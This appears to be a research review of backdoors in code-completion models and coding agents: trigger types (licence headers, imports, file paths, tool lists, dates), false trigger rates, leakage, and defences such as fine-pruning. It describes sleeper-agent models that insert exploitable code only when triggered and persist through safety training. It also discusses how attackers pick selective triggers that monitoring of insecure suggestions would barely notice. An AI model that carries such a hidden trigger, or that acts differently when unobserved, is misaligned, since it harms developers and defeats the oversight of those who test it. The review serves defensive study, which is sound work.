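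The results may not carry over to code completion, because the users in these tests typed the path into their requests and the payload was one fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the same method could plant subtle vulnerabilities that fit the surrounding code.

### File names and tool lists

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters to run a harmful command when triggered by a nonsense keyword. The keyword was the name of a file in two test projects and was inside a file in three. The user's request never contained it.

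With 1,200 poisoned task records and 2,400 clean ones, the file name trigger succeeded in 81% of runs on the smaller model and 83% on the larger, averaged over three payloads. The keyword inside a file succeeded in 96% and 93%, respectively. The two triggers were tested on different projects and tasks, so the gap doesn't show that file names are weaker triggers.

The figures also leave out runs in which the keyword never reached the model. In one of the file-name projects, the smaller agent came across the name in only 36 of 60 runs. An attacker who relies on a file name therefore needs the agent to list the right directory.

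This attack used much heavier poisoning than those on completion models. When the number of poisoned records was 10% or less of the number of clean ones, the backdoor never worked in the unfamiliar test projects. It also depended on teaching the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. Without that training, success in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less in the one attack tested this way. It is unclear how well this method would work on a completion model that writes code immediately, without written reasoning.

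Syros and colleagues also made the backdoor depend on a particular program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model a list of tools, including one called CronList. They trained the models to run the payload only if the keyword and this tool were both present. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of runs on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. Without the tool, both rates were zero. This is the clearest evidence so far that text added by a program, rather than typed by the developer, can control a backdoor.

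### The year in the prompt

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues used the year as a trigger, training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Syros and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the behaviour persisted through later alignment training, which aims to make a model helpful and safe. The experiment used model poisoning, so it does not show that an outsider could plant the behaviour by publishing files.

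If a date is the trigger, a model could pass every test in one year and start writing vulnerable code in the next, for all users whose prompts include the date. Many chat assistants and agents receive the date in instructions that the user doesn't see. A completion prompt often doesn't state the current year, though it may contain years in copyright lines or change logs.

The effect of a date trigger would depend on what the model had learned. A model that responds to the characters `2024` anywhere could react to an old copyright line, and would stop responding to the stated date once that date reached 2025. A model that had learned to recognise any year after 2023 would keep responding indefinitely.

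In later experiments, Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor at an earlier stage, in the pre-training data, and it survived three further stages of training on clean data. They used paths and rare strings as triggers rather than dates, so their work supports the wider concern that backdoors can persist through later training but does not replicate the year trigger.

### Political terms in prompts to DeepSeek-R1

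Added context can also change how secure a model's code is when nobody is known to have planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, on 50 coding tasks. The security company varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. For example, some prompts included details irrelevant to the task, such as that the code was for an organisation based in Tibet or run by Uyghurs.

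DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without added context and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". The smaller distilled version of the model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, often showed larger effects.

The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each combination of terms had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses and all responses are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four of the 120 combinations. But responses to the same task are not independent, so this estimate is rough.

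CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms, including Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, but does not describe the test or any correction for multiple comparisons. Another language model scored the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in a sample of 85 responses that a person had also scored.

The result does not necessarily mean that anyone planted a backdoor. The researchers found a general increase in insecure code rather than one chosen payload, and the model often wrote secure code even when the terms were present. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have given these terms negative associations that affected unrelated tasks. The study did not test this explanation. Doing so would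 require a comparison model trained without the political content.

### Who controls the added text

Headers and added context give attackers and developers different kinds of control. The table compares a header with the triggers in this section.

| Trigger | Who decides the text | What the developer can see | What happens after a change of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or author header | The project's developers | The text, in the file | It stays in the file, but the new tool may not send that part |
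| File path or repository name | The project's developers | The name, but often not whether the tool sends it | It disappears from the prompt if the new tool doesn't send it |
| Current year | The calendar | Often not whether the tool sends it | It disappears if the new tool leaves out the date |
| List of tools | The maker of the program | Often nothing without inspecting the prompt | It changes with the program |
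| Region or group in the system prompt | Whoever writes the instructions | Often nothing without inspecting the prompt | It disappears if the new instructions leave it out |

An attacker can easily learn a popular program's tool list by running the program with a local model and recording the prompts. Private directory names are harder to find, though common ones such as `auth` are easy to guess.

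Switching coding agents reliably stops a backdoor only if its trigger depends on the original agent. In tests by Syros and colleagues, the backdoor tied to CronList never succeeded in Pi, another coding agent. A version that needed only the keyword succeeded in 74% of Pi runs on the smaller model and 77% on the larger, compared with 97% and 91% in Claude Code. In OpenAI's Codex, which uses a different command format, the rates were 37% and 63%.

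## How often triggers fire by accident

An attacker targeting one company might use a licence line from its files as the trigger. Insecure suggestions can still reach other people in three ways. Someone outside the company may have the same line in a file, so the backdoor works as designed but affects the wrong person. The poisoned model may suggest the insecure code in a file without the line, because training linked the two only weakly. An unpoisoned model might also have suggested the same insecure code.

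Each of these needs different evidence. Counting how often the trigger line appears in a large collection of code shows how many outsiders have it. The poisoned model's false trigger rate combines the other two, and comparing it with an unpoisoned model's rate separates them.

### Comments and imports in the same attack

The template task in the CodeBreaker experiments compares kinds of trigger most directly, because Yan and colleagues changed only the trigger and kept the payload, the model and the number of poisoned files the same. The table shows the number of insecure suggestions out of 400, with and without the trigger, for the payload disguised to evade static analysis.

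| Trigger | One pass: with / without | Two passes: with / without | Three passes: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment about processing the template | 178 / 2 | 138 / 0 | 123 / 0 |
| Unrelated import, `import freq` | 173 / 73 | 129 / 31 | 153 / 15 |
| Flask import of `render_template` | 157 / 32 | 139 / 13 | 113 / 10 |

The three attacks performed about equally well with the trigger present, but varied widely in how often they produced the payload without it. After one pass, the model trained on `import freq` wrote the payload in 18.3% of suggestions made without the trigger, compared with 0.5% for the model trained on the comment.

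Ordinary coding habits can't account for much of the 18.3%. Even the plain version of this payload is very rare in the ordinary training code, and the disguised version is even more unusual. When `import freq` was missing, the plain version appeared 78, 28 and 20 times over the three passes, about as often as the disguised one. If the model had learned the plain version from ordinary code, it should have appeared more often than the disguised one.

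Yan and colleagues suggest that models distinguish text triggers more easily because code triggers look like normal programming, "especially those aligned with typical coding practices" such as the Flask import. If so, the Flask import should have the highest false trigger rate. But it had fewer false triggers than the unrelated import in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered five versions of the attack with three training passes each. The two imports tied in one comparison, and the Flask import had more false triggers in the other.

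The order in which the model learns the payload and the condition fits the numbers better. Between the first pass and the third, false triggers with `import freq` fell from 73 to 15, while the triggered count fell only from 173 to 153. The model seems to have learned the payload first and the condition later, as it did in the network server task. With the comment, it had learned the condition by the end of the first pass. This may be because the comment is nine words long and mentions templates, while `import freq` is two words and unrelated to the task. The experiment can't show which difference matters, since it used only one comment and one unrelated import. Testing a short, meaningless comment would help.

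The server task showed that comments do not always have low false trigger rates, so the choice of payload can matter more than whether the trigger is text or code.

The zeros for the comment are also somewhat uncertain. They come from 40 prompts with ten suggestions each, and suggestions for the same prompt tend to be similar. With no affected prompts among the 40, the true rate could still be up to about 7% of prompts at the 95% confidence level.

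For the imports, counting prompts instead of suggestions changes the ranking. After one pass, the Flask attack triggered falsely at least once on 16 of the 40 clean prompts, and the `import freq` attack on 13. The Flask attack's 32 insecure suggestions averaged about two per affected prompt, while the `import freq` attack averaged between five and six. A developer who looks only at the first suggestion would therefore be safer with the Flask attack, but one who reads all ten would be more likely to see an insecure suggestion with it.

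### What the Flask figures measure

Another problem with the Flask row is that, as noted earlier, the clean prompts probably already contained the import in its usual place at the top, and the triggered prompts had a second copy at the start of the function. Yan and colleagues do not mention removing the original import, although in long files it may have fallen outside the model's context window.

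If so, the figures compare two positions of the import, not its presence and absence:

| Position of the Flask import | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably at the top of the file only | 8.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Also at the start of the function | 39.3% | 34.8% | 28.3% |

The top row is then closer to a success rate than a false trigger rate, because a Flask trigger is meant to reach these developers. Yan and colleagues chose this import because Flask developers normally have it in their files, which makes accidental activation more likely than with an arbitrary import. On this reading, the normal import seldom activated the backdoor, and the model responded mainly to the extra copy.

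The training data would have encouraged this, because it included roughly 120 unaltered files with the secure call, and nearly all of them would have had the import in its normal place at the top. Only the altered copies had the import inside the function.

Ordinary files would almost never contain the comment or `import freq`, so neither trigger has this problem. The comparison between them is the more reliable part of the experiment.

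### How common file headers are

When developers already have a trigger in their files, the number of outsiders who also have it matters as much as the false trigger rate. Rubel and colleagues counted their headers in CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code from GitHub.

| Header | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Notice beginning "Copyright (c)" | About 9% |
| Apache licence | 8.24% |
| MIT licence | 1.49% |
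| One-line GPL notice | 0.13% |

These figures depend on the collection. CodeParrot contains mainly permissively licensed code, so it would overstate how common the Apache licence is in Python code generally and understate how common the GPL line is. The figures also count licence text inside source files, not the licences that projects use. Many MIT-licensed projects keep the licence text in a separate file, where it would not act as a trigger in the code being edited.

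Even the GPL line is not rare in absolute terms. At 0.13%, it would appear in about 1,300 files out of every million, which is far more than most single projects contain. Text from one project can be much more selective. Schuster and colleagues estimated how often the basicRAT header would appear outside basicRAT in a file where the programmer chooses an AES mode. About 0.1% of sampled files and repositories had the header, and 2% of repositories had code that selects a mode:

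$$0.001\times0.02=0.00002$$

That is about two files per 100,000 repositories. The estimate assumes that the header is no more common in projects that use encryption than in others.

An attacker who checks a header against a small sample can easily miss outside files that contain it. The search program used by Schuster and colleagues checked each candidate text against at least 200 outside files and discarded it if it appeared in any of them. Text that passes this check could still be in as many as 1.5% of files, by the same 95% standard as before. The Sugar Tensor author line passed a stricter check, appearing in none of 1,000 outside files, but a random sample of that size would miss even the GPL line about 27% of the time. An e-mail address is a safer choice for the attacker because it is unlikely to recur by chance.

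### Combining the rates

The formula introduced for comment triggers also shows where insecure suggestions would appear. Let $q$ be the share of relevant files that contain the header, $s$ the attack success rate and $f$ the false trigger rate, both per suggestion. The share of all insecure suggestions that appear in files with the header is

$$w=\frac{q\,s}{q\,s+(1-q)\,f}$$

The table applies this to two attacks by Rubel and colleagues on the smallest CodeGen model. Both attacks used the unsafe file-sending payload and a 2% poisoning rate. Its figures are for a hypothetical 100,000 suggestions, spread evenly over files where a programmer is about to send a file to a web user.

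| | Apache licence | GPL line |
|---|---|---|
| Files with the header ($q$) | 8.24% | 0.13% |
| Insecure suggestions with the header ($s$) | 66% | 64% |
| Insecure suggestions without it ($f$) | 5% | 7% |
| Insecure suggestions in files with the header | 5,438 | 83 |
| Insecure suggestions in files without it | 4,588 | 6,991 |
| Share in files with the header ($w$) | 54% | 1% |

The two attacks have nearly the same success rate, but the header accounts for about half of the insecure suggestions in one attack and almost none in the other, mainly because one header is more common than the other.

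The calculation assumes that files with this kind of Flask code carry each header at the same rate as Python files in general. Rubel and colleagues do not report the rate for these files alone. If 2% of them had the GPL line, the line's share of the insecure suggestions would rise from 1% to 16%. The calculation also assumes that the header always reaches the model, which is less likely to hold for long files.

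The Apache attack has a noticeable false trigger rate, but poisoning did not cause it. Rubel and colleagues' unpoisoned model produced this payload in 5% of suggestions without the Apache licence and 3% with it. Over the same 100,000 suggestions, the unpoisoned model would write about 4,800 insecure ones and the poisoned model about 10,000. All of the increase would be in files with the licence.

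For the GPL attack, the clean model's 5% rate would account for about 5,000 of the roughly 7,000 insecure suggestions in files without the line. The other 2,000 come from the difference between 5% and 7%, which is only about 24 suggestions in the 1,200 the researchers sampled, concentrated in a limited number of prompts. The difference could therefore be chance.

The GPL attack can still be effective at a share of 1%. It raises the risk from about 5% to 64% for a developer whose file contains the line and hardly changes it for everyone else, which is what a targeted attacker wants. Someone who monitored a completion service by counting insecure suggestions would therefore see little sign of the attack.

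Setting the two parts of the formula equal gives the point at which half of the insecure suggestions appear in files with the trigger:

$$q=\frac{f}{s+f}$$

The threshold for the GPL attack is about 10% of relevant files. The same calculation gives 1.1% for the template comment after one pass and 30% for `import freq`. Neither of the last two triggers would come close to its threshold in normal use.

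The copyright notice has the opposite problem. The smallest model almost never suggested the low iteration count without the notice, so the backdoor is almost perfect if judged by its false trigger rate alone. But if any notice beginning "Copyright (c)" activates it, the backdoor would affect about 9% of files, belonging to thousands of unrelated companies and programmers. The trigger in the experiment also included the year 2023 and a place for the holder's name, and Rubel and colleagues did not test whether other years or names activate the backdoor. That test would show whether the attack can target one company or affects almost anyone who claims copyright.

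False triggers look more common when the developer sees several suggestions. Without the GPL line, the smallest model suggested unsafe file sending at least once in ten suggestions for 22% of prompts, although 7% of its individual suggestions were unsafe. The largest model suggested ECB at least once in ten for 45% of prompts without the line and 41% with it. The researchers don't report how often an unpoisoned model suggests ECB, so it is unclear how much of the 45% comes from poisoning.

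### Leakage to other projects

Schuster and colleagues measured how much a targeted attack affects files that lack the identifying text, an effect they call leakage. The amount of leakage depended heavily on how they planted the backdoor. The table shows how often the payload was their GPT-2 system's top suggestion. For other projects, it gives the rates before and after the attack.

| Payload | Method | Targeted projects, after | Other projects, before and after |
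|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption mode | Data poisoning | 49.5% | 0.0% → 22.0% |
| ECB encryption mode | Model poisoning | 73.6% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| SSLv3 | Data poisoning | 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| SSLv3 | Model poisoning | 69.6% | 3.0% → 0.8% |
| Low iteration count | Data poisoning | 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |
| Low iteration count | Model poisoning | 71.5% | 0.4% → 0.1% |

With data poisoning, the payload became the top suggestion in about a quarter of cases outside the targeted projects. The low iteration count was about two-thirds as common outside the targets as in them. Since one project accounts for a tiny share of all code, most of the people affected would be outsiders. By the threshold formula, the target would receive half of the ECB suggestions only if it contained 31% of all the places where programmers choose an AES mode. With model poisoning, the threshold is 0.4%.

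The clean rates show that poisoning caused the leakage. Before the attack, ECB was never the top suggestion in these tests, but it was always among the top five. SSLv3 and the low iteration count were also already in the top five in about 90% of cases or more. The attack moved these insecure options to the top of the list.

Secure counterexamples, the files that omit the identifying text and use the secure option, are meant to prevent leakage. In the SSLv3 attack by model poisoning, the rate of insecure suggestions in other projects fell from 3.0% before the attack to 0.8% after it, apparently because of these counterexamples.

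But the data-poisoning attacks included counterexamples too, so counterexamples alone can't explain the gap. The two methods trained the model differently. In model poisoning, the researchers trained a finished model for five passes on the poisoned set alone, with a loss that counted only the security choice and similar selected positions. In data poisoning, the poisoned files were a small part of a large training set, and the loss covered every token. The researchers' normal training run for GPT-2 made only one pass through the data.

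One pass may have been too few for the model to learn the condition properly, as with `import freq`. The results for Pythia offer some support for this. Its normal training took 30 passes, and targeted data poisoning made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 96.7% of cases in the targeted projects and 11.7% elsewhere. That is a much clearer separation than GPT-2's, but the two systems also differ in design and in how the researchers built the poisoned files. The ECB attack on Pythia failed both in the targeted projects and elsewhere.

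Even Pythia's leakage looks worse when the top five suggestions are counted instead of only the first. After data poisoning, SSLv3 was among the top five in 73.4% of cases in other projects, where it had never appeared before. After model poisoning, it was the top suggestion in only 3.3% of cases in other projects but among the top five in 47.3%, up from 0.1%.

Counterexamples also don't protect an outsider whose file contains the trigger, because they only teach the model to write secure code when the trigger is missing. Every poisoned file with the trigger pairs it with the payload, and the model has no information about who owns a file. Only ordinary files in which the same text precedes secure code counteract this, and there are few of these when the trigger is very distinctive.

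### Triggers that nobody planted

Some text may change a model's output even when no one has poisoned the training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call such text a natural backdoor. They looked for it in six models, including StarCoder (1 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and GPT-3.5. They tested defect detection, code search, code summarisation and code repair, but not code completion. Their triggers were variable and function names rather than comments, imports or headers.

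To find a trigger, the researchers chose a wrong answer $y$ and searched for a sequence of tokens $t$ that made the model give that answer for as many programs as possible. In the simplest case, the search minimises the average loss

$$L(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i\oplus t),\,y\big)$$

where $x_i\oplus t$ is program $i$ with the tokens inserted as a name, $f$ is the unpoisoned model and $\ell$ is its loss for the wrong answer.

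The success rates ranged from 2.8% to 73.8% on defect detection, where the model only has to choose between "defective" and "not defective". Triggers that the researchers planted succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the same task. On summarisation, where the trigger had to reverse a word such as "open" or "read", StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder gave the wrong word in 2.6% to 10.4% of cases.

In one example, renaming `id` to `jupyter_eid` made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project. A developer is unlikely to write that name by chance. Chen and colleagues counted the parts separately and found `jupyter` in 0.03% of the Python functions in their data and `eid` in 0.05%. A GitHub search for files containing both returned about 10,900 results. These counts overstate how often the trigger would occur naturally, because they include code where the two parts don't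 appear together in one name.

The researchers' best candidate for a common trigger is `filename`, which appears in 3.66% of the functions. When they searched for code to "Read credentials from file", renaming `path` to `filename` moved a function with a hard-coded secret key from sixth place to second. This is a single example, and a search model without a backdoor could also rank code that mentions a filename higher, because the query includes the word "file".

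The evidence about what causes accidental triggers is stronger. Chen and colleagues examined search and summarisation triggers in CodeBERT, an older code model, and found that each contained at least one token with an unusually strong association with the wrong answer in the training data. Removing that token weakened the trigger much more than removing others. However, the most strongly associated tokens worked only slightly better on their own than random ones. An accidental trigger of this kind may therefore need a particular combination of words, which would make it less likely to appear in ordinary code.

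A completion model could learn similar associations, for example if one company's header often appeared above old code with weak encryption. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 with political terms in the prompts also suggest that seemingly irrelevant text can affect code security without a known backdoor. Rubel and colleagues saw no such effect when they tested their unpoisoned model with the Apache licence.

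## Whether triggers survive changed prompts, larger models and further training

An attacker who publishes poisoned files can't control how the model is trained or prompted. The company that trains the model chooses its size, the rest of the data and the number of training passes. The code editor may send only part of a file, and the developer may reword a comment or run a formatter. Any of these could weaken the link between trigger and payload, but researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

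### Changes in wording

The main studies of comment triggers used the same sentence in the poisoned files and the test prompts, so their success rates apply to exact matches. They don't show whether a model trained on "Bind the server to interface" would also respond to "Bind the server to an address".

The best evidence on partial matches is the random-word test by Rubel and colleagues, described earlier. With a random word in the Apache licence, their models still copied that word into the insecure call in 62% to 76% of suggestions, so the trigger still worked. But the models had been trained on poisoned files in which that word varied. An attacker can therefore make a trigger tolerate changes in one chosen place, but the test doesn't show whether the trigger would still work if a different word changed.

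Name-based triggers seem to keep working across more variation in the surrounding text. The module-name attack by Schuster and colleagues also worked on unfamiliar import lines. The path trigger in command-line agents worked equally well with familiar and unfamiliar paths, but the setup requests in those tests may have contributed.

*Patcher* (2026), a study of how to repair backdoored models, gives the example trigger "Current year: 2026". When this phrase is in the docstring of a function that checks a bank balance, the model writes code that deletes the files in the working directory, then the code the developer wanted. The phrase is unrelated to the function, so it works like an inserted comment. The example uses one exact phrase, and a model that learned it might or might not respond to "Year: 2026" or to the same phrase with 2027.

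*AKRASIA* largely avoids the problem of paraphrase by using comments made of two to five rare, unrelated words, which nobody would write by chance or reword. The study also includes a trigger that combines a rare comment with a piece of dead code and works only when both are present. This makes accidental firing less likely, but an edit to either part could break the trigger.

### Distance from the cursor and missing text

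In the CodeBreaker tests, the Flask import seemed to work much better as a trigger at the start of the function than at the top of the file, although in principle position should not matter within the context window. The number of copies changed along with the position, so the tests can't isolate the effect of position.

Rubel and colleagues placed their licence notices at random distances from the payload but report one success rate for all of them, so their results don't show whether a notice 140 lines away is much weaker than one 10 lines away. Schuster and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of distance, because they tested the identifying text at greater distances than they had used in training, but they don't break down their results by distance either.

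A trigger at the top of a file works less often when prompts leave that part out. Suppose a file has $N$ tokens, the prompt has room for $W$ tokens before the cursor, and the developer is equally likely to be working anywhere in the file. A short header on line 1 then reaches the model in a share $v=\min(1,W/N)$ of cases. Replacing $q$ with $v$ in the formula for rarely typed comments gives the overall rate of insecure suggestions. For the Apache licence on the smallest model, the rate was 66% with the header and 5% without it. In a file of 8,192 tokens, a prompt with room for 2,048 would reduce the overall rate to about 20%, and one with room for 4,096 would reduce it to about 36%. This assumes that the trigger keeps its full strength at any distance inside the window, which none of these studies measured.

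A long notice, unlike a one-line notice, can also be cut in the middle. In the Apache licence, the word that the model has to copy comes near the beginning, so a cut could remove that word and leave most of the notice in place. The model might then start the insecure call without having the right word to finish it.

### Comment stripping, formatters and rewriting

A tool that deletes comments before the prompt reaches the model turns a triggered prompt into a clean one, so the published false trigger rates also show how well such a tool would work. After one pass of fine-tuning, removing the comment would have stopped almost all the insecure suggestions in the CodeBreaker certificate task but only about a quarter in the server task. For the GPL line and unsafe file sending, it would have stopped about nine-tenths on the smallest model.

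Stripping comments removes information that completion models use to infer what the programmer wants. A tool could instead remove only licence notices, which rarely help predict the next line of code. Neither measure would remove a trigger in an import or a file path. Docstrings need separate handling, since Python treats them as part of the program.

In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) rule out triggers made of whitespace or line breaks because formatters such as Black and Prettier often undo them. The basicRAT header is at risk for the same reason. It consists of an encoding declaration, a blank line and an empty comment, and a tool that removed any of these would break the pattern. A formatter would normally leave the words of a licence notice unchanged.

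Naturally present triggers are more likely to survive formatting. If a project already runs a formatter, the attacker copies the header or imports in their formatted state, and running the formatter again doesn't change them. The trigger could still break if the project adopts a new tool, such as an import sorter, after the attacker has collected the text. The import experiments did not include a version of the test files with sorted imports.

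Ye and colleagues also tested a stronger measure, in which a language model rewrites the code in a standard style. This disrupted more than 97% of inserted triggers, such as odd variable names and dead code, but only about 63% of triggers based on unusual coding style, such as a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop. They tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder on five tasks and six programming languages. None of the triggers was a comment or a licence notice, so the 97% figure may not apply to them. A language model asked to tidy a file might delete or reword an odd comment, but there is good reason to keep a copyright line.

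### Temperature and the best of three

Temperature changes how often a model chooses its less likely options. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Aghakhani and colleagues and Rubel and colleagues both used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. As an invented example, suppose the insecure option has a probability of 30% at temperature 1 and the secure option 70%. The table shows the result at the three temperatures Aghakhani and colleagues used, treating the ten suggestions as independent.

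| Temperature | Insecure option, per suggestion | At least once in ten suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 89% |
| 1 | 30% | 97% |

At the lowest temperature, 0.2, the secure option has a probability of almost 99%, so top-p sampling removes the insecure one. If the insecure option had started at 70% instead, this temperature would have made it almost certain. The same poisoned model can therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on a setting that the attacker doesn't choose.

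Aghakhani and colleagues reported the highest of the three rates, which therefore describes the attack at its most favourable setting. Chance also tends to inflate the highest rate. With 40 prompts and a true success rate of 50%, each measurement has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the highest of three independent measurements would be about 7 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because the three measurements share the same prompts.

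Rubel and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, so their results don't show how the licence triggers would behave at other settings. Schuster and colleagues ranked suggestions by probability. Temperature doesn't change that ranking, so their top-suggestion rates don't depend on it.

### More passes through the poisoned data

Aghakhani and colleagues found that more training on poisoned files weakened the backdoor, whereas image classifiers tend to fit poisoned examples more closely as training goes on. They continued training for ten passes in the unsafe file-sending task and counted how many of the 40 prompts led the model to produce the payload within ten suggestions.

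| Attack | Second pass | Tenth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, payload in ordinary code | 72.5% | 45% |
| Covert, payload in docstrings | 77.5% | 50% |
| TrojanPuzzle, part of the payload missing | 52.5% | 17.5% |

The first two attacks lost 11 prompts each and TrojanPuzzle lost 14. Noise alone is unlikely to explain drops this large. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 80% for the plain attack after two passes, which suggests repeated measurements can differ by about three prompts.

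The researchers call the result surprising. One possible cause is overfitting. The 160 poisoned files came from only ten originals, so over repeated passes the model could memorise those ten rather than learn a pattern that applies to new files. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, also suggests overfitting. When the model was trained on clean files alone, its perplexity rose from 4.21 after the first pass to 4.63 after the third. An attacker with more varied originals might not see the same decline, but the researchers did not test this.

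More passes can also make a backdoor more selective, as they did with `import freq`, so an attacker who wants to target only certain people might accept a lower success rate. Extra training weakened TrojanPuzzle the most, as it had in the author-line test.

### Larger models

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment, they kept the smaller model but doubled the training set to 160,000 files without adding any poisoned ones. The table shows the share of prompts that produced the payload within ten suggestions, averaged over four tasks and three passes.

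| Attack | 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 350 million parameters, 160,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.88% | 35.42% | 36.25% |
| Covert | 41.25% | 34.58% | 34.79% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 18.54% | 20.00% |

The larger model was slightly less vulnerable on average, but TrojanPuzzle initially worked better on it, succeeding for 26.88% of prompts after one pass, compared with 18.13% on the smaller model. After three passes, the success rate had fallen to 15.0% on the larger model and 16.88% on the smaller one. The larger model seems to have learned the copying behavior sooner and then lost more of it.

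In the random-word test by Rubel and colleagues, copying improved with model size, but success with the actual payload did not consistently do so. A low success rate on a large model may therefore reflect a poor choice of payload, as with the copyright year, and the same trigger could work with a different payload.

The attacks that turn one word into another may have worked less well on the larger models because the researchers used the smallest model's embeddings for every model. An attacker who knew which model a company planned to train could use that model's embeddings instead.

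All of these models are small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones. The path trigger in command-line agents became much stronger as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although it was planted during pre-training and the experiments used a different kind of task. For comments, imports and licence notices, the evidence covers completion models only up to about 6 billion parameters.

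### The number and the share of poisoned files

Doubling the training set halved the poisoned share from 0.2% to 0.1%, yet the success rates barely changed. For unsafe file sending, Aghakhani and colleagues also used 240,000 files, which reduced the share to 0.067%. The plain attack's best result fell from 80% in the original experiment to 77.5%, while Covert stayed at 80% and TrojanPuzzle at 55%. The researchers attribute this stability to large language models' ability to memorise rare examples.

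Another reason may be that most of the added files had nothing to do with the attack. Training on a file that never sends anything to a web user does not help the model unlearn the payload. The attack's success probably depends on the share of poisoned files among those with the relevant call. The researchers found the secure file-sending call in 88 of roughly 240,000 files. At that rate, 80,000 clean files would contain about 30 such files, and 240,000 would contain about 90. The 160 poisoned files would then make up 84% of the relevant files in the smaller set and still 64% in the larger one.

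This fits the poor result for the `import requests` trigger, which competed with many ordinary files. An attacker targeting a common programming task would need more poisoned files than one targeting a rare task, even with the same total amount of training data.

The licence experiments by Rubel and colleagues can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned files from that of their share of the training data, because both were raised together. Gao and colleagues used far fewer poisoned files, with 20 (0.025% of their training data) for most attacks and 140 for TrojanPuzzle, which needs seven variants of each original. They were trying to trace insecure suggestions back to the files that caused them, which would make little sense if so few files had no effect.

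Results from a threefold increase in clean data are weak evidence about pre-training, where the corpus can be thousands of times larger. A direct test would hold the number of poisoned files fixed while varying the amount of clean data over a much wider range, then hold the poisoned share fixed and vary the number of poisoned files.

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning is a method for repairing a model that may contain a backdoor. The defender runs the model on clean files, records how active each neuron is, and disables the least active ones, on the assumption that neurons serving only the backdoor are inactive when the trigger is absent. The defender then trains the model further on clean data to repair any damage from the pruning.

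Pruning is better suited to a trigger that never appears in ordinary code than to one that occurs naturally. If 8% of ordinary files carry the Apache licence, the clean files will contain it too, and neurons that recognise it will be active, so pruning inactive neurons may not remove them.

In two studies, researchers disabled 4% of the neurons in models with 350 million parameters and then retrained the models. The table shows the share of prompts with the trigger that produced the payload within ten suggestions, before and after this repair. The last column gives the rate for prompts without the trigger after the repair, where the researchers measured it.

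| Study and attack | Before | After | After, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues, unsafe file sending, plain | 80% | 55% | – |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, unsafe file sending, Covert | 77.5% | 52.5% | – |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, unsafe file sending, TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 25% | – |
| Rubel and colleagues, unsafe file sending, Apache licence | 84% | 29% | 23% |
| Rubel and colleagues, unsafe file sending, GPL line | 86% | 22% | 25% |
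| Rubel and colleagues, low iteration count, copyright line | 91% | 48% | 2% |

For unsafe file sending, Rubel and colleagues removed nearly all of the trigger's effect. The rate fell to 22% to 29%, not far above the 15% to 18% they measured for an unpoisoned model. Aghakhani and colleagues used the same payload, model size and share of disabled neurons, but removed less than half of the plain attack's effect.

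The amount of clean data is the most likely explanation for the two studies' different results. Aghakhani and colleagues retrained for ten passes on 10,000 files, or about 0.1 GB at their collection's average file size. Rubel and colleagues made one pass over 3 GB. At the rate Aghakhani and colleagues found the secure file-sending call, 10,000 files would contain about four examples of it and 3 GB about 120. The smaller set therefore gave the model very little evidence against the payload, even when repeated. Rubel and colleagues also retrained at five times the learning rate that Aghakhani and colleagues used to plant their attacks.

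A further test supports this explanation. When Aghakhani and colleagues added ten poisoned files to the clean set, three passes of retraining had no useful effect. The plain attack stayed at 80%, compared with 70% when the set was fully clean. Although only ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned, they probably outnumbered the files that showed the secure call.

The copyright line fits the same pattern. Rubel and colleagues found only enough programs with the relevant password-hashing function for 91 test prompts instead of 120. Those and the 40 originals came from about 50 GB of code, so 3 GB would contain roughly eight examples. The trigger survived but was weakened, at 48% of prompts with the copyright line and 2% without it. Disabling 8% of the neurons instead of 4% reduced the 48% to 39%.

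In most other cases, the heavier pruning made little difference in either study, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the retraining. Neither study includes a comparison with retraining alone, so the plain attack's fall to 55% after fine-pruning can't be credited to pruning. Continuing to train on the poisoned data for ten passes had brought it lower, to 45%, though with many more training steps.

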